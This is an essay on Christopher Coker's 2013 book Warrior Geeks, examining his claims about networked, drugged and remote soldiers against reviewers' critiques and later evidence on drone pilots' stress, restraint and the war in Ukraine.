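# Christopher Coker's "Warrior Geeks" (2013): how technology changes soldiers and war

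## The book, its author and its central claim

*Warrior Geeks* is a 2013 book by the British scholar Christopher Coker about what happens to soldiers and to war's moral limits as machines and drugs take over more of what people in battle used to do for themselves. Hurst published the book in London, and Columbia University Press published it in the United States the same year.

Coker was born in 1953, taught international relations at the London School of Economics (LSE) from 1982 to 2019, and was still a director of its foreign policy think tank, LSE IDEAS, when he died in September 2023. He began with fairly conventional books on British and American foreign policy and turned in the 1990s to what war means to the people who fight it. In the memorial essay *Christopher Coker*, Henriksen counted 27 books and called him a phenomenologist of war, someone who studies war as a lived experience.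 The Daily Telegraph's obituary, which his old school reproduces as *Professor Christopher Coker (1966-1972)*, described him as "somewhat averse to modern technology", the subject of the more than 300 pages of *Warrior Geeks*.

The publisher's summary of *Warrior Geeks* lists three changes. Networks and sensors make soldiers part of a cybernetic system, a system of people and machines that steers itself by constant feedback. An army could use it to read and mould its soldiers' thoughts and emotions. Robots come to share the battlefield with people. And drugs may let an army re-engineer soldiers from the inside. Coker calls the outcome "post-human", a condition in which technology merges with people, alters them or pushes them aside. He wrote that this was "not a very pleasing term", a line Steve Redhead (2013) quoted in his Times Higher Education review, but that neither was "postmodern",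 which soldiers had ended up using regularly.

### How the argument runs

Coker starts from Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the fifth century BC, who called war "the human thing". Coker understood this as a claim about people as much as about war. In *Still 'the human thing'?*, Coker (2018) later explained why war should count as peculiarly human even though ants and chimpanzees also fight. He borrowed four questions that the Dutch ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked of any animal behaviour: how it began, what mechanisms keep it going, how it has developed over time, and what function it serves. Coker applied them to a single feature of war, people's willingness to die for territory.

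In Coker's account, war began when people had nowhere left to flee and stood to lose less by defending scarce resources than by giving them up. Any territorial animal might fight for the same reasons, but the mechanisms of human war also include literature, religion, history and myth. When someone asked the poet Edward Thomas why he had enlisted at thirty-seven, he scooped up a handful of English soil and answered, "literally for this". Over time, tribes based on kinship gave way to nations, whose members will die for strangers. Coker thought war persists because it serves a social function. A citizen can find meaning in his own death, and another citizen who sees the sacrifice can recover her faith in life.

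Coker therefore argues that war has made humans as much as humans have made war. In a *Global Policy* book review, Antoine Bousquet, a lecturer in international politics at Birkbeck, explained that Coker draws here on anthropology, evolutionary psychology, novels and soldiers' own testimony. The qualities at stake are courage, sacrifice, character and honour. They make up most of what Coker calls the warrior ethos, the values through which soldiers understand fighting as a vocation and not merely a job. It is easier to accept that war helped to form these qualities than that people still need war to have them. Coker allowed in 2018 that people can talk themselves out of war by telling different stories, so he did not think the bond between humans and war was unbreakable.

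The next step in the argument concerns restraint, and the classicist and military historian Victor Davis Hanson gives the clearest account of it. On Hanson's reading in *Same old warfare?*, the human side of war for Coker includes the muscular strength that killing took, the closeness of the enemy, hatred, and love of a just cause. Because war stirs people so deeply, they keep thinking about it and often try to make it rarer or less cruel. Without courage and the other emotions, the horror of war recedes too. So if war's limits depend on what people feel, technology that removes the feeling or the people may also remove the limits.

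This step involves two different restraints. One is a soldier's mercy in the moment, such as deciding not to shoot a man who is surrendering. The other is a society's reluctance to go to war, which depends on civilians knowing, at least second-hand, what fighting is like. Hanson's version of Coker is mostly about society's revulsion at war, which a robot army could weaken even if every robot obeyed the laws of war.

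The claim about mercy is shakier. Law, discipline and fear of reprisal also restrain soldiers, and none of them requires much tenderness. Emotion also feeds atrocity. In 2018 Coker himself listed revenge for heavy losses, racial contempt for the enemy and the pleasure some soldiers take in killing among the things that go wrong when humans are in control. A technology that dulled both pity and rage might make a battlefield more or less cruel, and the general argument doesn't settle which. Coker has shown a danger, but it would take evidence about a given device to establish whether that device brings it about.

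### Greeks, geeks and the two dimensions of war

The title puns on "geeks" and "Greeks", which stand for two attitudes to war. The geeks are scientific reductionists who treat a soldier's inner life as the surface effect of genes and brain chemistry and expect to control it one day. They want to "purge war of its existential and metaphysical elements", as Bousquet quotes from the book, and leave it only a means to an end (p. 291). The Greeks include people today who carry on a classical tradition in which war tests human character, and who care about the humanity of those whom states still send to fight.

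War's instrumental dimension is its use as a means to an end, such as seizing a province or toppling a government. Its existential dimension is the meaning it has for those who fight. In *Debating the Future of War*, an essay he finished less than two months before he died, Coker (2023) described the existential as a kind of power, the material and spiritual empowerment of those who fight. He used a separate word, "metaphysical", for sacrifice, the willingness to die as distinct from the willingness to kill. He thought this willingness to die makes war sacred to soldiers and civilians, and that no state or rebel movement could wage war without it.

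Coker had used these terms for years. In *Waging War Without Warriors?* (2002), he applied them to whole societies, arguing that Western states now treat war as a tool of foreign policy, whereas earlier communities had staked their survival on it. In *The Warrior Ethos* (2007), he argued that the existential dimension was "fast being hollowed out" and that technology threatened the warrior's agency, his capacity to act on his own judgment.

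Technology can change one dimension and leave the other more or less alone, and Coker's 2004 article *Biotechnology and War* gives examples. The longbow and then the cannon ruined an idea of courage, though people still fought for land and thrones. Knights had shown courage by the blows they gave, but men facing arrows or cannon showed it by the blows they could take. Industrial war then turned the warrior into a worker, measured by his productivity and predictability, and the information age made him a processor of data. This history supports Coker's argument because it shows that weapons change how soldiers see themselves. It also weakens the argument slightly, because courage survived each change in its meaning, and a reader may reasonably ask why it should not do so again.

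Bousquet stresses that Coker does not simply side with the humanities against the sciences. Coker knew the scientific literature and used it for his own purposes, objecting where he thought researchers had generalised too quickly or worked from too simple an idea of what a person is. He ultimately wanted to reconcile Greeks and geeks.

### If humanity is a process, what is there to lose?

Coker fears for our humanity but declines to say what it consists of. He thinks it has no essence and no final state; it is "a continuous and precarious process of becoming human" (p. xxv). He returned to the idea in 2018, siding with the American philosopher Richard Rorty. According to Rorty, the Greeks presupposed something unchangeable called "the human", while pragmatists like himself used the word for an open-ended project. Coker therefore takes his values from the Greeks but rejects their account of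 human nature, which is awkward because he wants to use them as a standard.

The objection is that if people have always been changing, and tools and weapons have always helped to change them, then a soldier with an implant is one more stage of becoming human. Coker came close to granting this in 2018, when he described the post-human as "just another step in our evolution" and left open whether fusing with machines would extend our humanity or threaten our control over our future. The historian Joanna Bourke is more severe. In *Killing in a Posthuman World*, she shares much of Coker's alarm about what armed forces do with these technologies, but she thinks the time for returning to any notion of humanity, innate or constructed, is over. "We can't go back," she wrote, and she did not want to. By including "constructed" notions, she rejects Coker's version of humanity as well as the Greek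 one.

Coker has an answer, though it requires a concession. If becoming human is a process that people carry out through choices they make and answer for, then a technology that took away the capacity to choose could stall or damage that process without violating any essence. Several passages that Bousquet cites fit this reading. The warrior seeks "the actualisation of their own personhood" (p. 268), people must commit to choices and bear responsibility for them (p. 182), and the future is a choice and not a destiny (p. 150). On this view, soldiers stand to lose moral agency, the capacity to make moral choices and be answerable for them.

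As a result, Coker can no longer object to change itself. He has to show that a soldier on a drug or in a network chooses less, not only that the soldier feels less or differs from Achilles. This weakens the broad complaint throughout the book's publicity that we are losing touch with our ancestors, but it leaves a narrower and better complaint that evidence can support or undermine.

### The hopeful book of 2004

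Nine years earlier Coker had apparently believed nearly the opposite. Blackwell's synopsis of his *The Future of War* (2004) presents the book as an alternative to most commentators' "nightmare vision" of a battlefield of drones and robots with no place for human intuition or will. Coker's own position in 2013 was much closer to that vision. In the 2004 book, according to the synopsis, new technology would free the warrior from the mass slaughter of the twentieth century, and soldiers would "once again find their humanity" in battle. The opening chapter is titled "The Re-Enchantment of War".

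The synopsis is promotional and may overstate the book's optimism. Another chapter is titled "The Death of Sacrifice", and the article Coker wrote in the same year is uneasy in places. In it he asked whether artificial endurance would force soldiers to rewrite the warrior ethos. Drawing on William Gibson's science fiction, he also imagined a caste of altered fighters who admire each other's speed and technical skill and have little respect for anyone not built like them. Two years earlier, he had predicted that future combatants would be technicians and even machines, emotionally cut off from the battlefield. His pessimism in 2013 was therefore not new, and his optimism in 2004 looks more like a temporary departure from it.

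The difference comes partly from what Coker was comparing the new technology with. A small force of highly capable individuals looks like a recovery of the warrior when compared with the trenches, where the soldier was a worker in a killing industry, but like a set of components when compared with the self-directing fighter he admired. He held throughout that the deepest effects would fall on the existential side of war. That view was compatible with both hope and fear, which suggests that the philosophy alone is not enough to predict whether a technology will do good or harm.

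His later statements are calmer. In *Will War still need us?*, a 2019 University of Oxford interview, he explained why humans are likely to keep control in future wars even as machines grow more autonomous. In 2023 he urged readers to be "constructively sceptical" about the pace of technological change.

### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers admired the book's range but disagreed about whether it added up to an argument. According to Quillette's *The Last of the Human Warriors* (2024), Coker drew more on novels, poetry, sociology and above all philosophy than on archives. *Warrior Geeks* moves between Thucydides, Joseph Conrad, neuroscience and film. Bousquet found the book "compelling and erudite" but observed that it offers no immediate solutions. Coker claimed common ground with science fiction and meant to extend features of the present systematically, not to predict the future.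 This is a fair defence against the charge of getting the future wrong, but a weaker one against a reader who accepts the warning and wants to know which technologies an army should refuse.

Redhead called the breadth of Coker's sources "breathtaking" but made the sharpest criticism of the method, arguing that in ranging so widely the book accepts too many conflicting perspectives on power and its relation to military technology. He preferred *War and Power in the 21st Century* (2001) by the political theorist Paul Hirst, which traces how new weapons change the way states fight and thereby shift power. Redhead did not list the contradictions, but Bousquet's friendlier account contains a likely one. Coker describes an all-embracing network that seems bound to absorb soldiers, yet he insists that the future is a choice. Both could be true if someone outside the network does the choosing, but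 a theory of power would have to identify who that is.

Bill Durodié had raised a related difficulty in *Death of the warrior ethos*, his 2008 review of Coker's 2007 book. He thought Coker was "mesmerised" by cybernetic warriors and unmanned aircraft and in danger of overstating what they do. Durodié reversed the causal story, arguing that societies that have lost confidence in human beings turn to technology and management to fill the gap. If he is right, banning a drug or a robot would treat only a symptom of that lost confidence. The two processes can reinforce each other, and Coker partly makes Durodié's point himself when he complains about geeks who distrust human frailty. In *The Drone Delusion*, Adrian Weale, an army officer, doubted the premise itself and judged the changes to be evolutionary rather than revolutionary.

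Shorter reviews were warm. Chris Buckham (2013), in *Warrior Geeks*, a review for Soldier Magazine, recommended the book but warned that it is neither easy nor comfortable to read. Hurst, the publisher, quotes only selected praise from reviews in Nature, the RUSI Journal, Parameters (the US Army War College Quarterly) and Current Intelligence, so the reviewers' overall verdicts are harder to judge. In those extracts, Nature's reviewer identifies the chief concern as military ingenuity "spiralling out of control", the Parameters reviewer finds the book brilliant and "deeply disconcerting", and Michael Innes of Current Intelligence admires its synthesis of literature, philosophy, history and science. The RUSI Journal's reviewer concedes that others had discussed robots and cyber war before Coker but credits him with a deeper, interdisciplinary treatment. Coker had close ties to that journal,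 having served on its advisory board, according to RUSI's *Professor Christopher Coker*.

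## Soldiers connected to networks and altered by drugs and implants

Armies could use technology to take away soldiers' moral agency in two ways. They can connect a soldier to a system that monitors him and acts on what it detects, or they can change his body and brain directly with drugs, implants or genetic modification. Coker worried about both, though he sometimes described research as if armies were already using it.

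### Watching the pilot

Coker's clearest example of monitoring is the drone pilot, who flies an unmanned aircraft from a distant ground station. Coker wrote in 2018 that "we now monitor" these pilots' brain rhythms, heart rate and eye movements to make sure they are concentrating. A pilot who seems to be getting stressed can be "shut off", and someone else takes over.

A system of this kind works as a loop that is meant to keep the pilot's condition within limits, as is done with altitude or fuel. Electrodes on the scalp measure the brain's electrical activity, while other sensors track the pulse and eyes. Software compares the readings with earlier ones recorded during good or bad performance and estimates how tired or overloaded the pilot is. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system warns the pilot, passes some of his tasks to automation or calls for a replacement, and then takes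 new readings.

None of this amounts to the thought-reading described in Hurst's summary of the book. A racing heart may come from fear, excitement or caffeine, and the software can only infer which.

That ambiguity matters morally because a pilot who is agitated by doubts that the people on his screen are lawful targets might produce much the same readings as one who is merely out of his depth. If the system replaces the doubting pilot, he never gets to refuse the order and his superiors never have to answer his objection. But an exhausted pilot chooses badly, and relieving him might prevent a death he would regret. Whether the sensor protects a pilot's judgment or removes it depends largely on who sees the reading and whether he gets to speak before he loses the controls.

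Coker's "now" was premature. His source for the example was a 2011 newspaper report, and the work that armed forces and their contractors have described publicly is mostly research. UAS Vision's *Brain & Body Measures Decode Cognitive Overload in RPAS Operators* describes a US Air Force laboratory that records brain, heart, muscle and eye signals during simulations to find when someone managing several drones becomes overloaded. In the U.S. Army's *USAARL researchers help aviators fight fatigue* (2025), Amanda Kelley of the army's aeromedical laboratory described predicting a drop in performance as still a goal. The laboratory's parent body, the Medical Research and Development Command, said the work might lead to sensors in flight gear and cockpit cameras. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Wearables Help Move Cognitive Workload Studies to the Field* (2025) reports that its engineers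 were using wearable sensors in December 2025 to study how operators respond to stress. Drone crews do pass control to one another in ordinary operations, but that is very different from letting a brain reading trigger the handover.

Such a monitor might also mostly detect exhaustion caused by work schedules. Between 2009 and 2011, Air Force researchers surveyed more than 800 drone pilots and sensor operators. Nearly half of those flying combat missions reported high stress and exhaustion, but they linked it more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat, according to *Many RPA Operators Feel under High Stress* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A commander could respond to those results by changing the schedule, but using sensors to replace tired pilots one at a time would let him leave it unchanged.

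### The soldier as a node

Coker's broader criticism of networks, as Bousquet relates it in Global Policy, is that only the system as a whole matters and the soldier becomes just one of its nodes. He loses his independence, and with it both comradeship and "respectful enmity", the regard that fighters can have for a worthy opponent (pp. 101–2). The reasoning is presumably that a node is designed to be replaceable, whereas comrades matter to each other as particular people, and that an enemy who appears only as data is hard to respect.

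Engineers had thought of pilots roughly as aircraft subsystems long before *Warrior Geeks*. In *Biotechnology and War*, Coker described the "Pilot Associate", a McDonnell Douglas programme that began in 1986. Its software would monitor all of an aircraft's subsystems, including the pilot, and act for him if he could not make a decision.

Independence is the part of the charge most relevant to moral agency, and connecting soldiers to networks can increase it as well as reduce it. Bourke uses the memoir of Matt Martin, who moved from conventional warplanes to the Predator drone. His instructor yelled at him to feel the aircraft, and considered him trained only when he crouched forward during landing to see over the nose, a useless movement because he was sitting on the ground. In Bourke's view, the network had extended Martin's sense of his own body without erasing him as a subject. She finds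 this alarming for other reasons, but it is not the dissolution of the subject that Coker feared.

Some people who advise armed forces are much more optimistic. In *The Next US Warfighting Advantage* (2025), an account of a talk published by the American defence research firm NSI, the neuroscientist Nicholas Wright argues that machines clarify the battlefield and speed up human decisions. He mentions the AlphaDogfight trials, in which AI beat human pilots at some aspects of aerial combat while humans remained better at other critical tasks. A soldier who can see more may well have more real options. But faster decisions aren't necessarily freer, because someone with two seconds to approve a machine's proposal will probably approve it.

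The claim about comradeship looks weaker. Industrial armies treated men as interchangeable and replaced casualties with strangers, but soldiers formed intense friendships anyway. A network might still break those bonds by scattering a unit across continents, but that would be mainly because of the distance rather than because each soldier had become a node.

### Changing the soldier from the inside

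Before *Warrior Geeks*, Coker had sorted the technologies that alter soldiers into three groups in his 2004 article. Performative technologies, such as cockpits built around the way a pilot processes information, change how people and machines work together. Behavioural technologies turn molecular biology into engineering tools and may eventually fuse living tissue with machinery. Normative technologies are genetic manipulation and synthetic drugs, which extend the abilities natural selection gave people and may change how soldiers regard their enemies. The labels are not very intuitive, since a drug that alters behaviour counts as "normative".

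Coker also classified biotechnology by its purpose. It can restore a normal function, as an artificial leg does. It can reconfigure a body for a new environment, and the word "cyborg" was coined for humans adapted in this way to outer space. It can also enhance a healthy person's abilities beyond normal, which Coker expected to be the aim of most military research. The boundaries depend on what counts as normal. A stimulant that returns a sleepless pilot to his usual alertness could count as restoration, but it could also count as enhancement, because a healthy person is normally less alert without sleep.

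Coker thought the genetic engineering of soldiers would probably come after 2050, if it happened at all. But armies can use genetic information without altering anyone, and his historical examples concern selection. In the 1970s the US Air Force Academy turned away carriers of the sickle-cell trait, most of them African Americans, because it feared that thin air would harm them. In 1992 the US military began collecting DNA from its personnel to identify the dead, and two Marines refused to give blood. Their case raised the fear that researchers would use the samples to find the genes of good soldiers or frightened ones.

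His most disturbing example in that article is an implant that would monitor a soldier's heartbeat and release a sedative without him noticing. It would combine the two routes, because the system monitoring the soldier would also drug him. He could not object to being calmed, because he would think the calm was his own.

### Is a fearless soldier brave?

Coker wrote in 2004 that one aim of breeding or engineering warriors would be to make them impervious to fear and so "more courageous (or foolhardy)". Aristotle would have called them foolhardy. He thought a brave man fears what deserves fear and stands firm anyway, and that someone who feared nothing would be a kind of madman. On this view, a drug that removes fear also removes courage. A soldier who takes it may defend a bridge just as well, but he has overcome no fear. He could not be a coward either, which is one way to understand the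 war of "no courage, no cowardice" that Hanson found in the book when reviewing it.

Armies have always interfered with fear, which is a difficulty for Coker's argument. Coker himself wrote that every army in history had tried to reduce stress by whatever means it had, and that alcohol was the oldest. Drill and the presence of friends also reduce it. Nobody takes back a medal because its holder had trained until his hands stopped shaking or had drunk rum before the attack. A defender of Coker could reply that training works through a soldier's understanding, since he learns which dangers are real and what to do about them, whereas a pill bypasses it. This reply has some merit, but rum also bypasses understanding, and loyalty to comrades often makes people act without stopping to think.

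It seems better to ask what the soldier knows and whether he could still refuse. A soldier calmed by a drug has a good claim to be brave if he understands that he may die and why he is staying. He may have taken the drug so that he would not run, much as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. In that case he made the brave choice earlier, when he was still afraid. A soldier has made no such choice if his officers order him to take the drug, if his implant sedates him in secret, or if the drug stops him recognising danger at all.

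An army also has duties to the people it sends to fight. Body armour lowers the risk of death, and no one thinks it dishonours the wearer. If a safe drug could prevent lasting mental injury, an army that withheld it to keep courage pure would be asking soldiers to suffer for an ideal held mostly by other people.

Guilt is a harder case than fear because remorse after killing can be part of understanding what one has done. Coker feared a "morally anaesthetised soldier" and pointed to experiments with propranolol, a beta-blocker that might weaken the emotional force of memories if someone takes it soon after a trauma. Bourke quotes Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, calling the idea a morning-after pill for "regret, remorse, pain, or guilt". A veteran who takes such a drug because he cannot sleep is a patient, but Coker's warning is strongest for a soldier who goes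 into battle knowing that he will not mind afterwards, because he has lost one reason for restraint. There is little evidence that any drug can have this effect. The early trials of propranolol enrolled injured civilians, not soldiers who had killed, and their results were mixed.

### What armies have actually used

Stimulants are the clearest case of enhancement in regular military use. The US Air Force has given its pilots dexamphetamine as "go pills", and Coker wrote that prescribed drugs kept its pilots awake for up to seventy-two hours. Drone operators have taken modafinil and methylphenidate (Ritalin), according to Common Dreams (2016), which drew on another outlet's report. So many operators quit in 2015 that the Air Force had to cut its flights, and the military was considering electrical brain stimulation as a safer way to keep the rest alert.

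Pilots sign a form saying that they take go pills voluntarily, but Bourke notes that a pilot who refuses may be barred from flying, which makes their consent doubtful. The drugs also complicate responsibility. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian soldiers who were training near Kandahar, killing four. Defence lawyers blamed the amphetamines that the Air Force had supplied, but the Air Force still found him guilty of dereliction of duty. It may have been right to hold him fully responsible, but a military that does so can hardly also make taking the drugs a condition of the job.

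Coker's forecasts about hardware have been inaccurate. In 2018 he wrote that we were "about to see" the TALOS suit, powered armour inspired by the *Iron Man* films, and that internet contact lenses would soon follow. US Special Operations Command, which had started TALOS in 2013, gave up on the complete suit in 2019. The suit was not fit for close combat, but the command kept some of its components for other uses.

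Brain–machine interfaces have advanced further, but they are not part of soldiers' equipment. Coker's 2004 article mentions monkeys whose brain signals worked a robotic arm hundreds of miles away. Burnett's *Drones, robots and microchips* reports that on his 2013 book tour Coker talked of implanted microchips that would monitor brain waves. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since announced that brain signals can command more than one aircraft, though the aircraft were simulated. The military aviation site Fighter Sweep took the result to mean drone swarms might soon follow. A British company steered a real drone with a headset at a London conference, but Shephard Media's *Could mind control drones be about to enter the battlefield?* describes this as a demonstration of the concept. NSI's *SMA Mind Tech Nexus Speaker Series* (2024) shows defence interest in the field, listing talks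 on brain–machine interfaces and on monitoring soldiers' bodies. But Jolivet (2025) still wrote that piloting drones by brain signal "could one day" happen. Implants have most benefited paralysed patients, by restoring lost function.

Headsets offer the best test of the networked soldier, because the US Army tried to issue them in bulk. Its Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was meant to lay maps, targets and other data over what a soldier sees. In June 2026 the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that three attempts in eight years had delivered no operational capability. Nearly 10,000 headsets are going into storage. In an army evaluation cited by the GAO, soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment (Army Times, *US Army will mothball 10000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*, 2026). Task & Purpose reported that troops on the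 US–Mexico border used more than 400 later prototypes, so the technology has had limited use in the field. Weale had objected to Coker's book that a soldier's basic equipment had changed little since the Second World War, and this evidence suggests he was closer to the truth about the infantry than Coker was.

The army is continuing with a successor programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command. It chose two companies, Anduril and Rivet, and by October 2026 Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototypes, according to Terrill (2026) in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*.

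The network behind the headsets is growing much faster. The same month, Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the army's new command system, Next Generation Command and Control, to more units (Lawrence 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B*). The army hopes to have the system in service everywhere by 2032, though GAO auditors found that the army had not yet estimated its full lifetime cost. Such a system can make a soldier a node, in that he sends and receives data through it, without measuring how he feels.

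Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, imagines a soldier who commands an AI agent, which in turn commands robots and drones. This would give the soldier more power than any rifleman has had, but he would depend on the agent for most of what he knew about what the robots and drones were doing.

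## Drones and the soldier's distance from killing

According to Redhead, Coker describes drone crews who work in an "office" in the back of a truck in the United States and guide aircraft over Afghanistan or Pakistan, some 7,000 miles away. He objects to this kind of warfare for three reasons. The crews are beyond the enemy's reach, so they risk nothing and need no courage. Killing on a screen feels unreal to them, like a video game. And because killing is so easy for them, it no longer arouses the revulsion that holds soldiers and societies back from war.

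In Hanson's summary of Coker, "pale nerds" in distant bunkers leave no place for courage, the horror of war recedes without such emotions, and war becomes a video game in which only the people away from the consoles bleed. The summary moves within a few lines from the operators' safety to their detachment from killing, but either can exist without the other. A bomber crew over Germany in 1943 was in great danger and hardly saw anyone it killed, whereas a drone crew may be perfectly safe and watch a man die in close-up.

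### Courage and danger

In the Literary Review in April 2013, Weale called drones flown from the outskirts of Las Vegas by commuters "little more than a curiosity". He pointed out that bomber crews were remote from their targets long before drones, and argued that some veterans of the Second World War had already come across remotely guided weapons. He also argued that neither the soldier's equipment nor the planning of operations, which he considered the core of war, had changed much. When he joined the army, officers wrote their orders on stencils. Now they take laptops into the field and tend to write longer orders.

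The bomber comparison answers the complaint about unreality well. Hanson's father flew on the raid that burned Tokyo in March 1945, and he recalled fireballs visible from nearly a hundred miles away. But the comparison doesn't answer the complaint about courage, because bomber crews were far from their victims but still in great danger. About 44 per cent of the aircrew in Britain's Bomber Command died. A drone crew in Nevada that goes home for dinner is safe in a way those men never were.

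Hanson's own objection does concern courage. He says geeks are human too, so the enemy may try to kill the people who control the machines, and some of those operators may prove heroic by staying at their joysticks while everything burns. He finds Coker's answer in the book's final pages, which suggest that war's rules may change for the first time because humans as we know them will no longer be the only ones conducting it. This seems to me to postpone the question more than answer it. It may hold for fighters remade by drugs or genetics, or for machines that choose their own targets, but Hanson's objection still applies when an ordinary person is flying the drone.

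The war in Ukraine has since confirmed Hanson's view. Many pilots there fly small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which they steer by live video from the drone's camera. These drones have a short range, so their pilots have to stay near the front. According to Dowling's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*, drones now make any movement deadly up to 25 kilometres from the line of contact. The pilots work inside this zone, where the enemy looks for them.

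Rubicon, a drone centre that the Russian defence minister set up in August 2024, hunts Ukrainian drone pilots, and Ukrainian forces target its members in turn. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) reports that it grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to roughly 5,000 a year later, though the quality of its recruits fell somewhat. In an operation called Vivaldi, the Ukrainian general Andrii Biletskyi's corps used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found, and he said the unit's morale fell sharply (Zoria, 2026, *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*). In November 2026 Ukraine announced that it had hit four Russian drone control posts in a single day, including one of Rubicon's (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Wipes Out Base of Russia's Elite Rubicon Drone Unit* reports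 that a strike on a Rubicon base in Berdyansk killed up to 100 operators. These are one side's figures and may well be inflated. Even so, the effort both armies put into killing drone pilots shows that the pilots are not safe.

Coker was right about the crews he described, but largely because they were fighting the Taliban, who could not reach them in Nevada. Once both sides have drones and the pilots work within range of the enemy, they are in danger again and need courage, though mostly the courage to stay put and keep working.

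The philosopher Robert Sparrow, also writing in 2013, made a more careful case about character. He asked whether people who fight from a desk can practise the virtues that armies expect of warriors, such as courage, loyalty, honour and mercy. A drone operator can show moral courage by refusing a bad order, but he cannot share his comrades' danger, and his aircraft cannot take a prisoner. If virtues come from practice, an army that moves much of its fighting to desks may produce fewer people who have them, and it will lack them when it has to send soldiers into danger. The war in Ukraine weakens Sparrow's argument about courage and loyalty more than his argument about mercy.

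### Does killing on a screen feel real?

Redhead saw support for Coker's thesis in a remark by Prince Harry, who had talked about killing in Afghanistan in language better suited to a video game. The example is odd because Harry was the gunner in an Apache attack helicopter above the battlefield, so people evidently can talk that way without being 7,000 miles from the fighting.

The most direct evidence comes from *Distance in War* (Campo, 2015). Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, interviewed more than a hundred Predator and Reaper drone crew members, all of whom had killed. Every one of them rejected the comparison with a video game. Nearly three-quarters had reacted emotionally to their first kill, and 94 per cent had either reacted emotionally or changed in their thinking or social behaviour. One man zoomed in on the body and could not talk to his wife that night. Four days later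 he began thinking about a child who would grow up without a father, and after two weeks he broke down and sought help.

Campo's findings call for caution, partly because he was an officer interviewing fellow officers and airmen with the Air Force's support. They found the comparison to a game insulting, and few would have told him it was accurate. Only about a third reported negative emotions after a first kill. Campo also had no comparison group, and he concedes that distance may make the reaction weaker than it is for other combatants. He claims only that it has not fallen to zero. This refutes writers who had said that crews see blips and do not fully grasp that the blips are people, but it does not rule out that the screen makes killing somewhat easier.

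Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, studied the medical records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers who served between 2012 and 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. Clinicians diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 3.26 per cent of the operators and 6.87 per cent of the other soldiers. Operators were younger and less likely to have combat experience, but their risk was still 34 per cent lower after adjusting for these and other differences. They were also 35 per cent less likely to be screened for PTSD, so doctors may have missed some cases. Among soldiers who were screened, operators scored about the same as the others after adjustment.

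Low PTSD rates among drone operators are good news for their health, but they don't show whether killing feels real to them. Nelson and colleagues point out that anyone who believes operators have a video-game mentality would also expect less PTSD, because an operator who feels little has little to recover from. The rates might also be low simply because operators are out of danger.

The Air Force's figures are more mixed. Between 2003 and 2019, its drone pilots were diagnosed with mental or behavioural problems at less than half the rate of a comparison group of Air Force personnel that excluded drone crews and pilots of crewed aircraft. Other members of drone crews, such as the sensor operators who run the cameras, had about the same overall rate as the comparison group, but their rate of PTSD was 32 per cent higher. Pilots and sensor operators watch the same strikes, so what they see is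 unlikely to explain the difference between them. Selection may explain some of it, as may the rule that pilots with a mental-health diagnosis must stop flying, which gives them a good reason to avoid seeing a doctor.

Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth, who has studied British Reaper crews, gives a better account of what the camera does. In *The Distance Paradox* he argues that physical and psychological distance grew together for most of military history, as weapons reached further and their users saw less. A Reaper crew is further from its target than any bomber crew, but the "visual intimacy" of the camera's picture makes the crew see the target as human again. In slides for a talk, *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations* (2019), Lee quotes someone who had killed from both a conventional aircraft and a Reaper and was surprised that "the body's reactions are the same":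 the dry mouth, the hairs rising on the neck, the sick feeling in the stomach. This is only one person's account, but it compares the two at first hand. A sensor operator called Simmo described watching a prisoner's beheading on his screen and being "powerless to do anything about it". For him, distance removed the chance to act without dulling the experience.

Ukrainian drone pilots have the same intimacy with their targets, but they are not 7,000 miles away. Terajima (2026) interviewed six former pilots for *Never look at the face*, published in the Kyiv Independent. Dmytro Havinskyi, a fifty-year-old father of three, followed the rule in the title because a face "could stick with you for the rest of your life". Nobody would need such a rule if the screen made people seem unreal. But Havinskyi had also served in the infantry, and he said the video feed works as a filter. The next day he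 would remember a kill as if it were a frightening film, though he later realised that something still lingered in him. Serhii, who is twenty-six and thinks he killed about 130 people, agreed that the work was easier than an infantryman's because the screen spared him the screams and the smell of corpses. But he sometimes reflects that his home village of 300 to 400 people could not replace 130 in ten years.

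A third pilot, Mariia, called killing Russian soldiers "a joy" and said that when her crew worked together it was like playing a video game. None of Campo's Americans would say that. Mariia saw the excitement as a way to protect her mind, which is nearly the opposite of what Coker feared. She said she treats the work as a game because she knows it isn't one. Lee, whom Terajima also interviewed, warned that such pilots may suffer harm years later.

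Six people cannot represent an army, and better figures may take time. In December 2025 the final draft of the annual US defence bill ordered the Pentagon to compare drone operators and analysts with other aircrew and with troops in ground combat roles, according to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025). Campo lacked this comparison. But Molly Campbell, a drone specialist at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that the study would look back at an early and very American kind of drone war, and would probably not cover short-range fighting like Ukraine's.

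### Does distance weaken restraint?

A pilot can feel strong emotion and still fire, so this evidence about emotion doesn't prove much about restraint. Campo also asked about restraint. Twenty-two of his interviewees described a time when their superiors told them to strike but something "did not feel right". They looked further, worked out for themselves what was happening on the ground and argued for another course. All twenty-two believed they had prevented civilian casualties or other unintended damage. Another 4 per cent of the sample disliked killing so much that they took steps to avoid it, and half of those hid this from their peers and commanders.

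This suggests that safety can make mercy easier. Nobody was shooting at these crews, so they could wait, as a frightened infantryman often cannot. This also partly answers Sparrow's doubt about whether crews can show mercy from a desk. The evidence is weakened by the fact that people remember the strikes they stopped more readily than the ones they should have stopped, and Campo had no way to count the strikes they should have stopped.

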